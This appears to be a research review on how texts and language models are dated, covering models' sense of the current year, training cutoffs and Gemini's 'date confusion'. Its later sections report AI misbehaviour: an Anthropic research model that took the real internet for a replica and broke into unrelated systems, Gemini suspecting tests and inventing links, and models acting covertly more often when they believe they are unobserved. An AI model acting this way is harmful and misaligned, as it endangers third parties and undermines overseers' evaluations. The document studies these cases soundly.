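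Style can also reveal that a text was written later than the period it imitates. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, along with each book's publication date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained on American writing from 1810 to 2009, most often dated the genuine passages to the early twentieth century and GPT-4o's imitations to the twenty-first.

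The researchers compared the two sets of estimates with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.310 when GPT-4o was given one example of period prose and 0.350 when it was given twenty, so more examples didn't help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 0.002 after further training on about two thousand passages from the period. This also shows a weakness in the dating model, which could no longer distinguish these imitations from real prose by their dates. In a separate test with a similarly trained model, human experts still chose the genuine passage more often than any imitation.

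Newer models have mostly closed this gap without special training. In *Chronologic*, GPT-4o's answers sounded 79 years too modern on average, while those of GPT-6 Astra were off by only 4 years. A dating system that relies on style could now easily mistake a new imitation for an old text. Underwood and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise model-written prose, and it still clearly distinguished GPT-6 Astra's answers from human writing. But they advise against giving this measure much weight, because further training can easily improve a model's score.

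### Can a general-purpose model do the dating itself?

All of these systems were built specifically to date texts. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 directly test how well general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude date undated news articles or web pages, and the closest studies each measure something slightly different.

Fittschen and colleagues needed dates for the books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, to sort them into periods. They asked three models when each of 1,054 works was written and compared the answers with dates they had researched by hand.

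| Model | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 84% |

The models saw only the title and the author, so the test measures what they remembered about the books. They would remember little about an obscure pamphlet or a new web page. GPT-4o's two figures are almost the same, so when it missed, it usually missed by more than ten years. The comparison also slightly favours GPT-4o, because Fittschen and colleagues rechecked the works it had got wrong and accepted either date when they found a second plausible one.

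*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could date economic figures presented with almost no text. If the model recognised old figures, it might also remember what happened to the currency afterwards. A typical input named a statistic, such as Australia's monthly trade balance, and gave the actual, expected and previous values. The model had to name the year, between 1996 and 2024. When it named a given year, it was right 5.68 per cent of the time on average, and it correctly identified 4.17 per cent of the releases from a given year. Random guessing among 29 years would succeed about 3.4 per cent of the time. The result eases the concern about remembered currency movements, but it shows little about how well models can date articles, which contain names and events.

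The check by Wang and colleagues comes closest to dating ordinary web pages, although the model only had to decide whether each page was public before 1 July 2026. The model judged each page's text as it appeared at the time of the check, and could search the web if the timing was unclear. The system withheld 16 per cent of the 302,561 pages because they contained later information or their timing remained unclear.

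The model reviewed 3,087 pages at both low and high reasoning effort and reached the same decision on 95.7 per cent of them. At high effort, it found later information in only 14 of the pages that passed at low effort. These figures measure the model's consistency rather than its accuracy, because it could have made the same mistake both times. Testing its accuracy would require pages whose dates were known from another source, such as archived copies.

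### Copies and pages with several dates

Even a perfect analysis of a text's wording would date only its composition, which may have happened long before the copy was made. Repushko and Chepel point out that a system working only from text would date a first-century copy of Homer by Homer's language, placing it many centuries too early. They therefore limited their dating test to documents such as letters and receipts, which people usually wrote down when they composed them.

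On the web, the same limitation is often harmless. A system that reads only the wording should date the republished magazine article to 2021, which is the date a reader needs to judge the sentence about X. However, if an editor had confirmed in June 2024, before reposting the article, that every sentence still held, the unchanged text would be good evidence about 2024, but the system couldn't tell this from the wording.

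Some documents have no single date. Scanned old books can contain stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes that modern libraries added. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model trained only on old texts, lists these among the additions that its developers had to filter out. Dictionaries mix words from many periods even when one person wrote them, so *Shamela* left them out of its dating test.

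Partly updated web pages are the hardest to date, because the formula assumes that the whole text was written on one date. Suppose a page has twenty sentences from 2017 and one that an editor added in 2023. Nobody in 2017 could have written the new sentence, so P(text | date) is zero for 2017 and the formula places the entire page in 2023 or later. This makes the other twenty sentences seem six years newer than they are. Averaging the two dates wouldn't help, because it would give 2020, when no part of the page was written.

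One solution is to date each part of a page separately. Jatowt and colleagues did this in 2007 by searching archived copies of the page for the first appearance of each part. They used a binary search, which checks the middle copy, discards the half that can't contain the first appearance, and repeats. Carbon Date, which used the same technique to find old links, needed fewer than 15 steps to search more than 23,000 copies of CNN's home page.

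The search assumes that an element stays on the page once it has appeared. If an editor removed a paragraph and later restored it, the search might find the restoration rather than the original addition. The result also can't be more precise than the archive, and the delay before the first capture can range from a few hours to more than a year.

Wang and colleagues use a simpler approach. Their system first removes lists of recommended stories and similar blocks, so that a new headline doesn't count against an old article. If the main text still contains anything from after the chosen date, the system withholds the whole page, because the remaining sentences might hint at what happened later. That suits a forecasting test, where leaked information does more harm than a lost page. But a model answering an ordinary question would also lose the page's older sentences, even if most were still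 true.

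## What year does a model think it is, and where does that come from?

When a prompt contains no date, a model still has to assume a current date, if only to choose between "was" and "is". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured that assumption in two ways and traced each result to the training data. The two results come from different stages of training, and changing one usually doesn't change the other.

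### Two measures of the current year

One measure uses verb tense. The researchers gave a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and read off its probabilities for the next word. Someone writing after 1960 will almost always continue with "was" or "were", while for 2060 "will" is a better guess. For every year from 1950 to 2050, the researchers compared the combined probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones.

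In an invented example, a model gives the past forms 60 per cent of the probability and the present and future forms 33 per cent for 2022, then 41 and 52 per cent for 2023, so its associative current year is 2023. Present and future forms count together because English often uses "is" for both. The measure ignores the remaining 7 per cent, which goes to other words. In every base model (one that has only been through pre-training) the researchers tested, the five verb forms took more than 90 per cent of the probability on average.

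The other measure, the declarative current year, is the average of the years a model gives when asked what year it is, rounded to a whole number. The researchers gave each model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" For base models, they used unfinished text instead, such as "Today, the year is".

### How closely verb tense matches the training cutoff

Across 13 base models with training cutoffs between 2020 and 2023, the associative year missed the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It was right for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. An older method based on perplexity, explained later in this section, missed by 2.71 years and was always too early. However, that method finds the version of Wikipedia that a model knows best, so part of its "error" is a real difference between how recent the model's knowledge of Wikipedia is and when its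 training data end.

Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months. More than half of that error comes from one model, OLMo2-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released along with its training data. Its cutoff is December 2023, and the year-only prompt gives 2024, but the prompt with months puts the switch from past to future forms in January 2029. The model may give the two forms nearly equal probabilities over a long stretch, so that a tiny difference moves the crossing point by years. The other twelve models miss by less than five months on average.

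The switch from past to present tense also appeared with six other openings, including "In the magic show in 2015, there magically". Van Adrichem and colleagues also put the verb before the year and compared whole sentences, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015". The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the cutoff and dropped sharply at it. So part of the signal is that a model's training data contain few sentences about years after the cutoff.

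### The associative year follows counts in pre-training text

The OLMo2 training data are public, so the researchers could check whether the models' use of tense matches the text they learned from. The models were pre-trained first on a large general web collection, then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. The researchers built two simple predictors from a portion of each. One counted which verbs follow the exact words "In [year] there" for each year. The other counted how often each year and verb form occur in the same sentence. They then calculated the associative year from these counts, treating them as a model's probabilities.

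| | Associative year, stage 1 | Associative year, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The years in all four rows are later after the second stage. Across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the associative year stayed roughly stable within each stage, jumped at the boundary, and then kept its new value through all later training. Nobody pre-trained a model on text with altered dates, so this evidence is correlational. Still, the year estimated by counting words is within a year of both models' years after stage 2.

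### The declarative year settles in fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, each OLMo2 model's answer to what year it was varied across the ten prompts. At the end of pre-training, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger model's averaged 2016. For both models, the probability of the year given was only about 6 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, with average probabilities of 60 and 52.5 per cent. Later training stages changed this very little.

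Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, or because the example responses mention certain years. The most frequent year in OLMo2's examples was 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered data to separate the two explanations.

They first deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the data, with no years in it. The model fine-tuned on this data answered 2021 to all nine prompts that produced a year. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make its answers consistent, even without years to copy. But a control model fine-tuned on the full data answered 2023, with a probability of 47.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the first model's answer.

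Next, they kept all the examples and added a constant to every four-digit number in them. They made eight models this way, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven gave exactly the shifted year (2223 for the 200-year shift), and the eighth was off by one year.

Developers can reuse fine-tuning examples from one model to the next, since examples such as an explanation of photosynthesis do not go out of date. If most of those examples date from 2023, a model with much newer pre-training data could still answer that it is 2023.

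### Tracing both years inside the model

The researchers looked for where OLMo2-7B stores the information that decides the tense by changing its internal computations as it ran. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. Suppose the model reads "In 1960, there" and is about to produce "was". The researchers replace some of its numbers with the ones it computed at the same place for "In 2060, there". If the output changes to "will", those numbers carry the information that decides the tense.

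Between layers 4 and 22, swapping just one weighted combination of the activations at the last token of the year reliably changed the tense. Swapping a randomly chosen combination gave the expected tense in only 14 per cent of cases, and in those cases both years called for the same tense anyway. The procedure also failed completely on a model with random parameters, so the search doesn't produce this result in just any model.

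Using words in place of the year, as in "In summary there", also mostly failed. But when the inserted numbers came from the 1789 in the sum "999 - 1 + 1789 is", the tense changed as expected more than 90 per cent of the time in five early layers. This no longer worked by the last layers. The model therefore seems to register the size of a four-digit number in early layers, and only later whether the number stands for a year.

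For the direct question, the researchers used a cruder intervention. They replaced the output of selected components with zeros, one token and five layers at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. For the tense prompt, the most influential tokens under this method were those of the year, as expected. For direct questions, the most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, whether or not it had anything to do with time. The other important places differed between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism, but the method disables only one token at a time, so it could miss a mechanism spread thinly over many tokens.

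### Attempts to change the year

If both measures depended on a single stored date, changing that date should change both. The researchers tried three ways of changing it in versions of OLMo2-1B. They put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, for every year from 1900 to 2250. They measured the associative year of the eight models fine-tuned on shifted dates. They also used techniques that edit a small part of a model's parameters so that certain prompts produce a chosen answer.

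| Method | Declarative year matches target | Associative year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% of 351 | 1.4% of 351 |
| System prompt, after fine-tuning with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% of 351 | 1.7% of 351 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Editing aimed at the declarative year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Editing aimed at the associative year | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

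The jump from 50.7 to 94.6 per cent came from adding the same sentence, "The current year is 2023", to every fine-tuning example. Although no example gave a different year, the model learned to use whatever year the sentence stated. Its average error fell from 6.82 years to 0.45.

The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the system prompt contained. The 1.7 per cent that matched is about six of the 351 targets. Those six must all fall within that range, so some would probably have matched without any prompt.

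Fine-tuning on shifted years had a less regular effect. All four models trained on earlier dates switched tense at 2020. Forward shifts of 6, 18 and 35 years moved the switch to 2029, 2040 and 2050, against targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058. With a shift of 200 years, the switch came at 2022. The models shifted by 18 and 35 years switched at roughly the right point but often strongly preferred the wrong tense in other years. The researchers compared each model's tenses for all years with an ideal that changes completely at the target. Lower scores are better, and giving past and future equal chances throughout would score 0.69. These two models scored 1.24 and 1.52.

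Editing worked best for the associative year. Five of the eight edits produced the exact target year, and the other three came within six years of it. The edits used phrases such as "In 1995 he" and "During 1995 they", and the change carried over to the test, which was worded differently. It didn't carry over to the direct question, which the edited models still answered with 2022 or 2023.

The contrast is weaker in some other models. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on two families of downloadable models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A number followed by "B" in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters.

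| Model | Declarative year matches target | Associative year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The researchers read these figures as a failure of prompting, since no model came close to shifting both years reliably. But an exact match for 53.3 per cent of 351 different years can't be luck. The system prompt clearly affects verb tense in the largest Qwen model, and in two small models it changed the tense more often than it changed the stated year. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen3.5 9B hardly shifts its tense. The study included no model with more than 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the largest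 commercial models would behave.

### Is the tense switch a belief about the present?

A model's verb tenses might reflect only which words usually follow which years, much as people write the old year on a form in January out of habit, even though they know the year has changed. Plain word counts can reproduce the tenses, which supports this reading. So does the result with the sums, in which a number that wasn't a date could still change the tense.

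Van Adrichem and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the models' knowledge of events implies the same present. In one, they replaced the year with one of 29 event descriptions, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, more than two years after the OLMo2 cutoff, but the models preferred the past tense for them and for every earlier event. The models may not have known about the 2026 games, but the result shows that the switch away from the past tense depends on having a year in the text.

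In the other test, the models had to name the latest instance of something that recurs, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. If they applied one sense of the present throughout, their answers to all 18 questions should have fitted 2023. The base models gave the 2023 answer only 4 per cent of the time and named a real but older host or winner 81 per cent of the time. Their fine-tuned versions declined to answer more than half of the questions.

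The declarative year isn't obviously a belief either. A model that answers "2041" after reading "The current year is 2041" shows only that it can copy a number. To count as a belief about the present, the year would have to affect conclusions that don't involve verb tense or a question about the date. For example, a model told that it is 2041 should work out that someone born in 2000 is about 41, and treat an election planned for 2035 as past and its list of prime ministers as out of date.

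Researchers could test the two readings by editing a model's weights to move its associative year to 2041, leaving the date out of the prompt, and asking such questions. The associative year is only a word association if just the verbs change, but more than that if ages and expectations change too. The edited OLMo2 models failed one version of this test because they still named 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year, but nobody has reported results for the other questions.

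*ViAdminShift* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models use a date given in the prompt. It asks about places in Vietnam that a 2025 reform merged into others, and records whether an answer reflects only the old map. Without a date, 12 of 16 models already gave old-only answers 89 to 100 per cent of the time. The exceptions were Muse-Glimmer and three Claude models (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1), which did so 6 to 70 per cent of the time. A system prompt with a date after the reform lowered that range to 0 to 38 per cent, and one with a date before the reform raised it to 80 to 100 per cent. The date changed which facts these four models reported, which copying alone can't explain. However, they might have taken the date as the period the question was about, rather than as the present.

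### Why the last months before a cutoff look thin

A model without a date in its prompt could estimate the current date by adding some time to its training cutoff. This method requires an accurate cutoff date, but models' estimates of their own cutoffs tend to be too early.

One reason a model may place its cutoff too early is that people go on writing about events for years. Suppose each month's events eventually produce 1,000 web pages, 400 in the same month and 600 spread evenly over the next three years. Training data ending in June 2026 would include all 1,000 pages about June 2023, 600 about June 2025 and at most 400 about June 2026. The model's knowledge would fade gradually towards the end, so if it judged its cutoff by where that knowledge becomes thin, its estimate would be well before the true date.

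Software shows a similar decline. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three widely used libraries of ready-made code. Accuracy was almost the same across versions for functions that never changed, but it fell with newer versions for functions that did. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5 to 10 points on the changed functions. The researchers checked whether the newest versions were too close to the models' cutoffs, but this didn't explain the decline. Slow adoption would explain it, because a recent version has had less time to appear in other people's programs. Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference, much as stating the year didn't improve the small OLMo2 model's use of tense.

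### Old copies in new crawls

Text about recent events is scarce, and a new crawl also brings in a lot of old text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the perplexity method mentioned earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A model usually has lower perplexity on text that appeared often in its training data.

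The researchers took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles and collected each one's monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of every version and averaged the results by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. A model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources, so the researchers used a separate set of *New York Times* articles to find its effective cutoff for news.

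Three of the models were trained on the Pile, which included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Their perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues found the cause by searching RedPajama's training data for texts that closely matched some version of a Wikipedia article. More than 80 per cent of the matches were versions from before 2023. They came largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Its crawls from 2023 contained Wikipedia text dating back as far as 2016, because other websites copy articles and never update them. Another collection, RefinedWeb, excludes Wikipedia's own site, but a model trained only on that collection still best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

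Developers normally try to remove duplicates, but some programs keep both copies of an article if they differ by a few spaces or citation numbers. Removing more duplicates doesn't necessarily help. A version of the model Pythia was trained on the Pile without duplicates. Without the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, it no longer had a sharp minimum at that date, and its effective cutoff moved earlier. Comparing new pages against old ones may also delete a page on which only a few key facts have changed. For that reason, *TiC-LM* (2025), which assembled more than ten years of Common Crawl by month, removed duplicates only within each month.

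The problem also appears in later models. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same method to five OLMo2 and Llama 3 models with training data up to December 2023 and found effective cutoffs for Wikipedia between September 2018 and November 2020.

Old copies and slow accumulation both skew the training data toward whatever was true for longest. In the example of chief executive X, who took over in 2020 and left in September 2023, a model with data to December 2023 would have been trained on more than three years of pages naming X and about three months of pages naming the successor.

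### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

The perplexity method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses questions instead. It has 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, roughly seven a week, and nobody could have answered them reliably before the events happened. One question was on what date the actor Adan Canto died. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another model then compared the answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 2. On a sample of 500 questions, these scores closely matched those of two human raters.

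The researchers ordered the scores by event date and used an algorithm to look for abrupt changes in the average. The last sharp drop suggests where a model's useful knowledge ends. They also asked each model for its cutoff and looked up any cutoff date its developer had published.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct or Nov 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
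| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 (June in OpenAI's documentation) | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |

All four models give a date for their own cutoff that is too early, by between nine months and almost three years. The full comparison covers 23 models with a published cutoff. Seventeen gave an earlier date than the developer did, six gave the same month, and none gave a later one. Four of the six are Llama models, and their developer, Meta, may have included the date in their fine-tuning examples.

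Thin recent data can't explain all of these errors. Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 on questions about events up to November 2024, yet it gave a cutoff a year earlier. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that training may have made gpt-oss-120b too cautious in describing its knowledge, or that it simply judges its knowledge badly. A model may also copy another model's cutoff. GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, had a cutoff of September 2021, and the web is full of its answers. A later model trained on those answers could repeat the date as its own. The experiments with shifted years make this plausible because they show that models readily adopt the dates in their examples.

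The measured dates also have problems. More than a dozen of the 35 models, from nine developers, show a drop in February 2023. The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's main pre-training may have used data up to early 2023, followed by smaller updates. That could be true of one model, but it would be odd for nine developers' main training data to end in the same month, so the questions may have become harder from that point on.

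Refusals also complicate the measurement. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 46.8 per cent of questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, and 95.1 per cent of those about later events. A model trained to decline questions about recent news may be able to answer more of them than its score shows. gpt-oss-120b declined only 32.2 per cent of questions about events after its measured cutoff, and answered most of the rest incorrectly.

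For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025. On its page for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines the reliable cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The five-month gap is about what we would expect if text about recent events accumulates slowly, though Fable 5.1 has no such gap. A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff, by up to a few months according to Paleka and colleagues. They recommend treating a model's release date as the only firm limit, provided that nobody has since added news to its system prompt.

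## Why do some models refuse to believe the date they are given?

Some models treat the correct date in their prompt as fictional, simulated or mistaken, even though it should make up for an early training cutoff. This behaviour is known as date confusion. Such a model may still answer "2026" when asked for the year, because it can state a year without reasoning from it. Most of the documented cases involve Google's Gemini models.

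### What users reported

Users of Gemini 2.5 had already described the problem in 2025, in a Google developer forum discussion called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. One had shared a picture from a security camera, and the model replied that the year was wrong. Another found that the model gave the right date in the Gemini app but kept giving May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. A third explained that the app gives the model tools to look up the date.

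The best-known case is Gemini 3, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried a day before its release on 18 November 2025 (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). In his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025), the model would not accept that it was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it articles, Wikipedia entries and image search results, it called them AI-generated and cited small details as proof. Karpathy later noticed that the search tool was off. With the tool on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

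Some of this doubt was sensible, since a user can easily fake a picture and Karpathy suspects that the early version had an out-of-date system prompt. But an old system prompt doesn't explain why the model also claimed to see signs of forgery in genuine pictures.

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, used the released model to edit her work. This time the system prompt gave the correct date. Mowshowitz reproduces parts of the model's reasoning, the text it generates before its reply. Google shows users a lightly summarised version of this text. In it, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as imaginary.

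Blair got the edits she had asked for, and the reply didn't mention any of this, but its quality may still have suffered. The model wrote that it would concentrate on flow, clarity and internal consistency, and if it took the news report for fiction, it had no reason to check the facts.

Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, found the same split between reasoning and reply three months later, in Gemini 3 Pro with web search. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had taken search results from 2026 for satire or an "alternate reality", partly because they mentioned a second Trump term. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it reasoned that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were speculative.

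Kaufman writes that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and tokens on such scenarios. Its riskiest plan came when a user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model interpreted this as a request for a "future forecast" presented as "current news", which could easily include events that never happened.

At least one user did receive invented material. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another discussion on Google's forum, the user was converting a website with Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war, but none of the links worked. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. Date confusion may not have caused the invented links, since models also invent links about periods they know well.

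### From an unexpected date to a suspected test

In some of these cases, the model doubted the date and then suspected that it was being tested. When Kaufman asked about the vice president hosting a show from the White House, it judged the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing how it handled future scenarios. The prompt correctly gave the date as 12 February 2026, but the model treated this as further evidence of a test.

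It is somewhat logical for a model that is sure it is 2024 to conclude that articles from 2026 are invented, and that anyone who invents several articles that agree with each other probably has a reason, such as a test. Further evidence then can't correct the mistake, because more articles only make the test look more elaborate. The model never seriously considers that time has passed since its training. Karpathy's model accepted the date once it could search for itself, but another user whom Mowshowitz cites found that Gemini doubted its search results too.

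Anthropic describes a more serious example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An internal research model was doing a hacking exercise. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. The model tested whether what it had reached was real. At one point it suggested that the true date wasn't June 2026 and that the exercise was running in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". It concluded that it was in a replica, attacked systems unrelated to the exercise, and got into one of them.

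The date was only one of the model's clues. It also judged some replies too fast for the real internet, so the incident doesn't show that doubt about the date caused the attack.

Anthropic saw similar reasoning in simulated scenarios that it built after the incidents. A Claude model saw that its environment gave the date as 1 August 2026. It assumed that the year was 2025, so it reasoned that security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, would date from 2025 on the real internet. It correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, but it was wrong about the year.

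A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher reports that a model acted covertly more often when passages about being tested were removed from its reasoning, and less often when such passages were inserted. But in Anthropic's incident, the model attacked other people's systems while it believed they were part of a simulation. A model that misreads the date could therefore look safer than it is in one setting and do more damage in another.

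### Possible causes and what they predict

One explanation is that text written before a model's cutoff mentions later years only in forecasts, plans and fiction, so the model learns that a passage set in one of those years isn't a report of real events. If this is enough to cause date confusion, every model should doubt dates after its cutoff, whatever example responses it was fine-tuned on. Models with later cutoffs should also start doubting at later years, and prompts that give no hint of the date shouldn't cause the confusion.

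Another possible cause is training on artificial tasks, which may teach models to suspect that they are being tested. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Many of these tasks take place on imitation websites or in made-up companies, where the model really is in a simulation. Anthropic thinks this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Blair suspects something similar of Gemini.

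If this explanation is right, suspicion should grow during RL and also appear in tasks unrelated to recent events. Some of Blair's observations fit this. On a casual coding task that needed no web search, Gemini put the chance that it was being evaluated at 10 to 65 per cent. But the system prompt may still have contained a date, so this example doesn't rule out the first explanation.

Models may also pick up the habit from other models. If the model that writes the examples for supervised fine-tuning (the teacher) treats recent dates as hypothetical in its reasoning, the model trained on them (the student) may learn to do the same. If so, whether a given pre-trained model becomes confused about the date after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should depend on which teacher wrote its examples.

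A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether training a model to resist prompt injection might make it distrust surprising documents in general. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document to take control of a model, often with strange claims about the model's situation. If so, the model should trust the date in its system prompt more than the dates on web pages. Kaufman's example is evidence against this, since the model treated the date in its prompt as another sign of a test.

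Several of these causes could operate together. Copying can explain how date confusion passes from one model to the next, but not how the first teacher model acquired it.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested the copying explanation in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026). The team investigated why unwanted traits survive when developers remove examples of them from the fine-tuning data. The three traits it studied were date confusion, expressions of distress, and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario.

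To measure date confusion, the researchers wrote 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model then checked each response, including the reasoning, for doubt that it really was 2026. The score is the percentage of responses with such doubt. A response with a good summary still counts as confused if its reasoning questions the date, so the score measures the behaviour Kaufman saw in the reasoning, not how often the final answers were wrong.

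The team compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which shows date confusion after its normal fine-tuning, with the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which doesn't. The two models differ in their pre-training, their fine-tuning prompts and the responses to those prompts. To separate these factors, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and prepared four sets of responses. One set was Olmo's original responses, written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

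Date confusion persisted when the model learned from responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it learned from Olmo's original responses or from those written by Kimi or GLM. The pre-trained model and the prompts were the same each time, so the difference must come from the responses.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the training-data explanation. Gemini 3 Flash had the same gap in its knowledge of 2026 in all four runs, and the gap alone didn't make it reject the date. The gap may still be necessary for a model to reject the date, since a model trained on plenty of ordinary text from 2026 would have less reason to doubt the year.

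The team also mixed Olmo's and Gemini's responses at random in different proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which suggests that many examples each contribute a little. Each teacher was more confused about the date than the student trained on its responses.

The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from examples unrelated to that trait. The effect requires both models to have started from the same initial parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not, so subliminal learning probably isn't the cause here.

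### Why deleting the examples barely helped

The researchers then picked out the prompts that mattered most, the 734 for which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and treated them differently from the remaining 9,266.

| The 734 prompts with dates | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
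| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Present, almost as strong as with no deletion |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | Absent |

Gemini's responses to about 7 per cent of the prompts were enough to produce date confusion. Replacing those responses removed it, but deleting those prompts had little effect.

The difference arises because deletion removes only some of the evidence against the behaviour the developers want. It leaves the student with no examples of how to treat a date, so the student has to infer this from thousands of other responses, all written by Gemini. Replacement also adds evidence for that behaviour, through 734 examples by models that handle dates without the same suspicion.

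The persona selection model, one theory that the team considers, treats training as a search for the kind of assistant that would have written all the examples. In an invented example, the Gemini responses without dates make an assistant who doubts dates nine times as likely as one who accepts them. Deleting every example with a date leaves those odds unchanged. If the student is instead trained on ten responses that accept a date, each half as likely to come from the doubting assistant as from the accepting one, the odds become 9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 to 114, and the student ends up accepting dates.

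A simpler possibility is that the 9,266 remaining examples contain mild signs of the same habit, such as calling a plain question hypothetical, which a filter for dates would miss. The student could then generalise from these to open doubt about the year. The team couldn't tell which explanation is right.

The same experiment provides some evidence that the student learned to doubt dates mainly from how the teacher wrote about dates, rather than from a general suspicion of tests. In 2,327 cases, Gemini or Olmo mentioned that it might be in a simulation. If suspicion of tests were the source of date confusion, changing these responses should have had an unusually large effect on it. The effect was no larger than the number of changed examples would predict, and the same was true of refusals and role-play.

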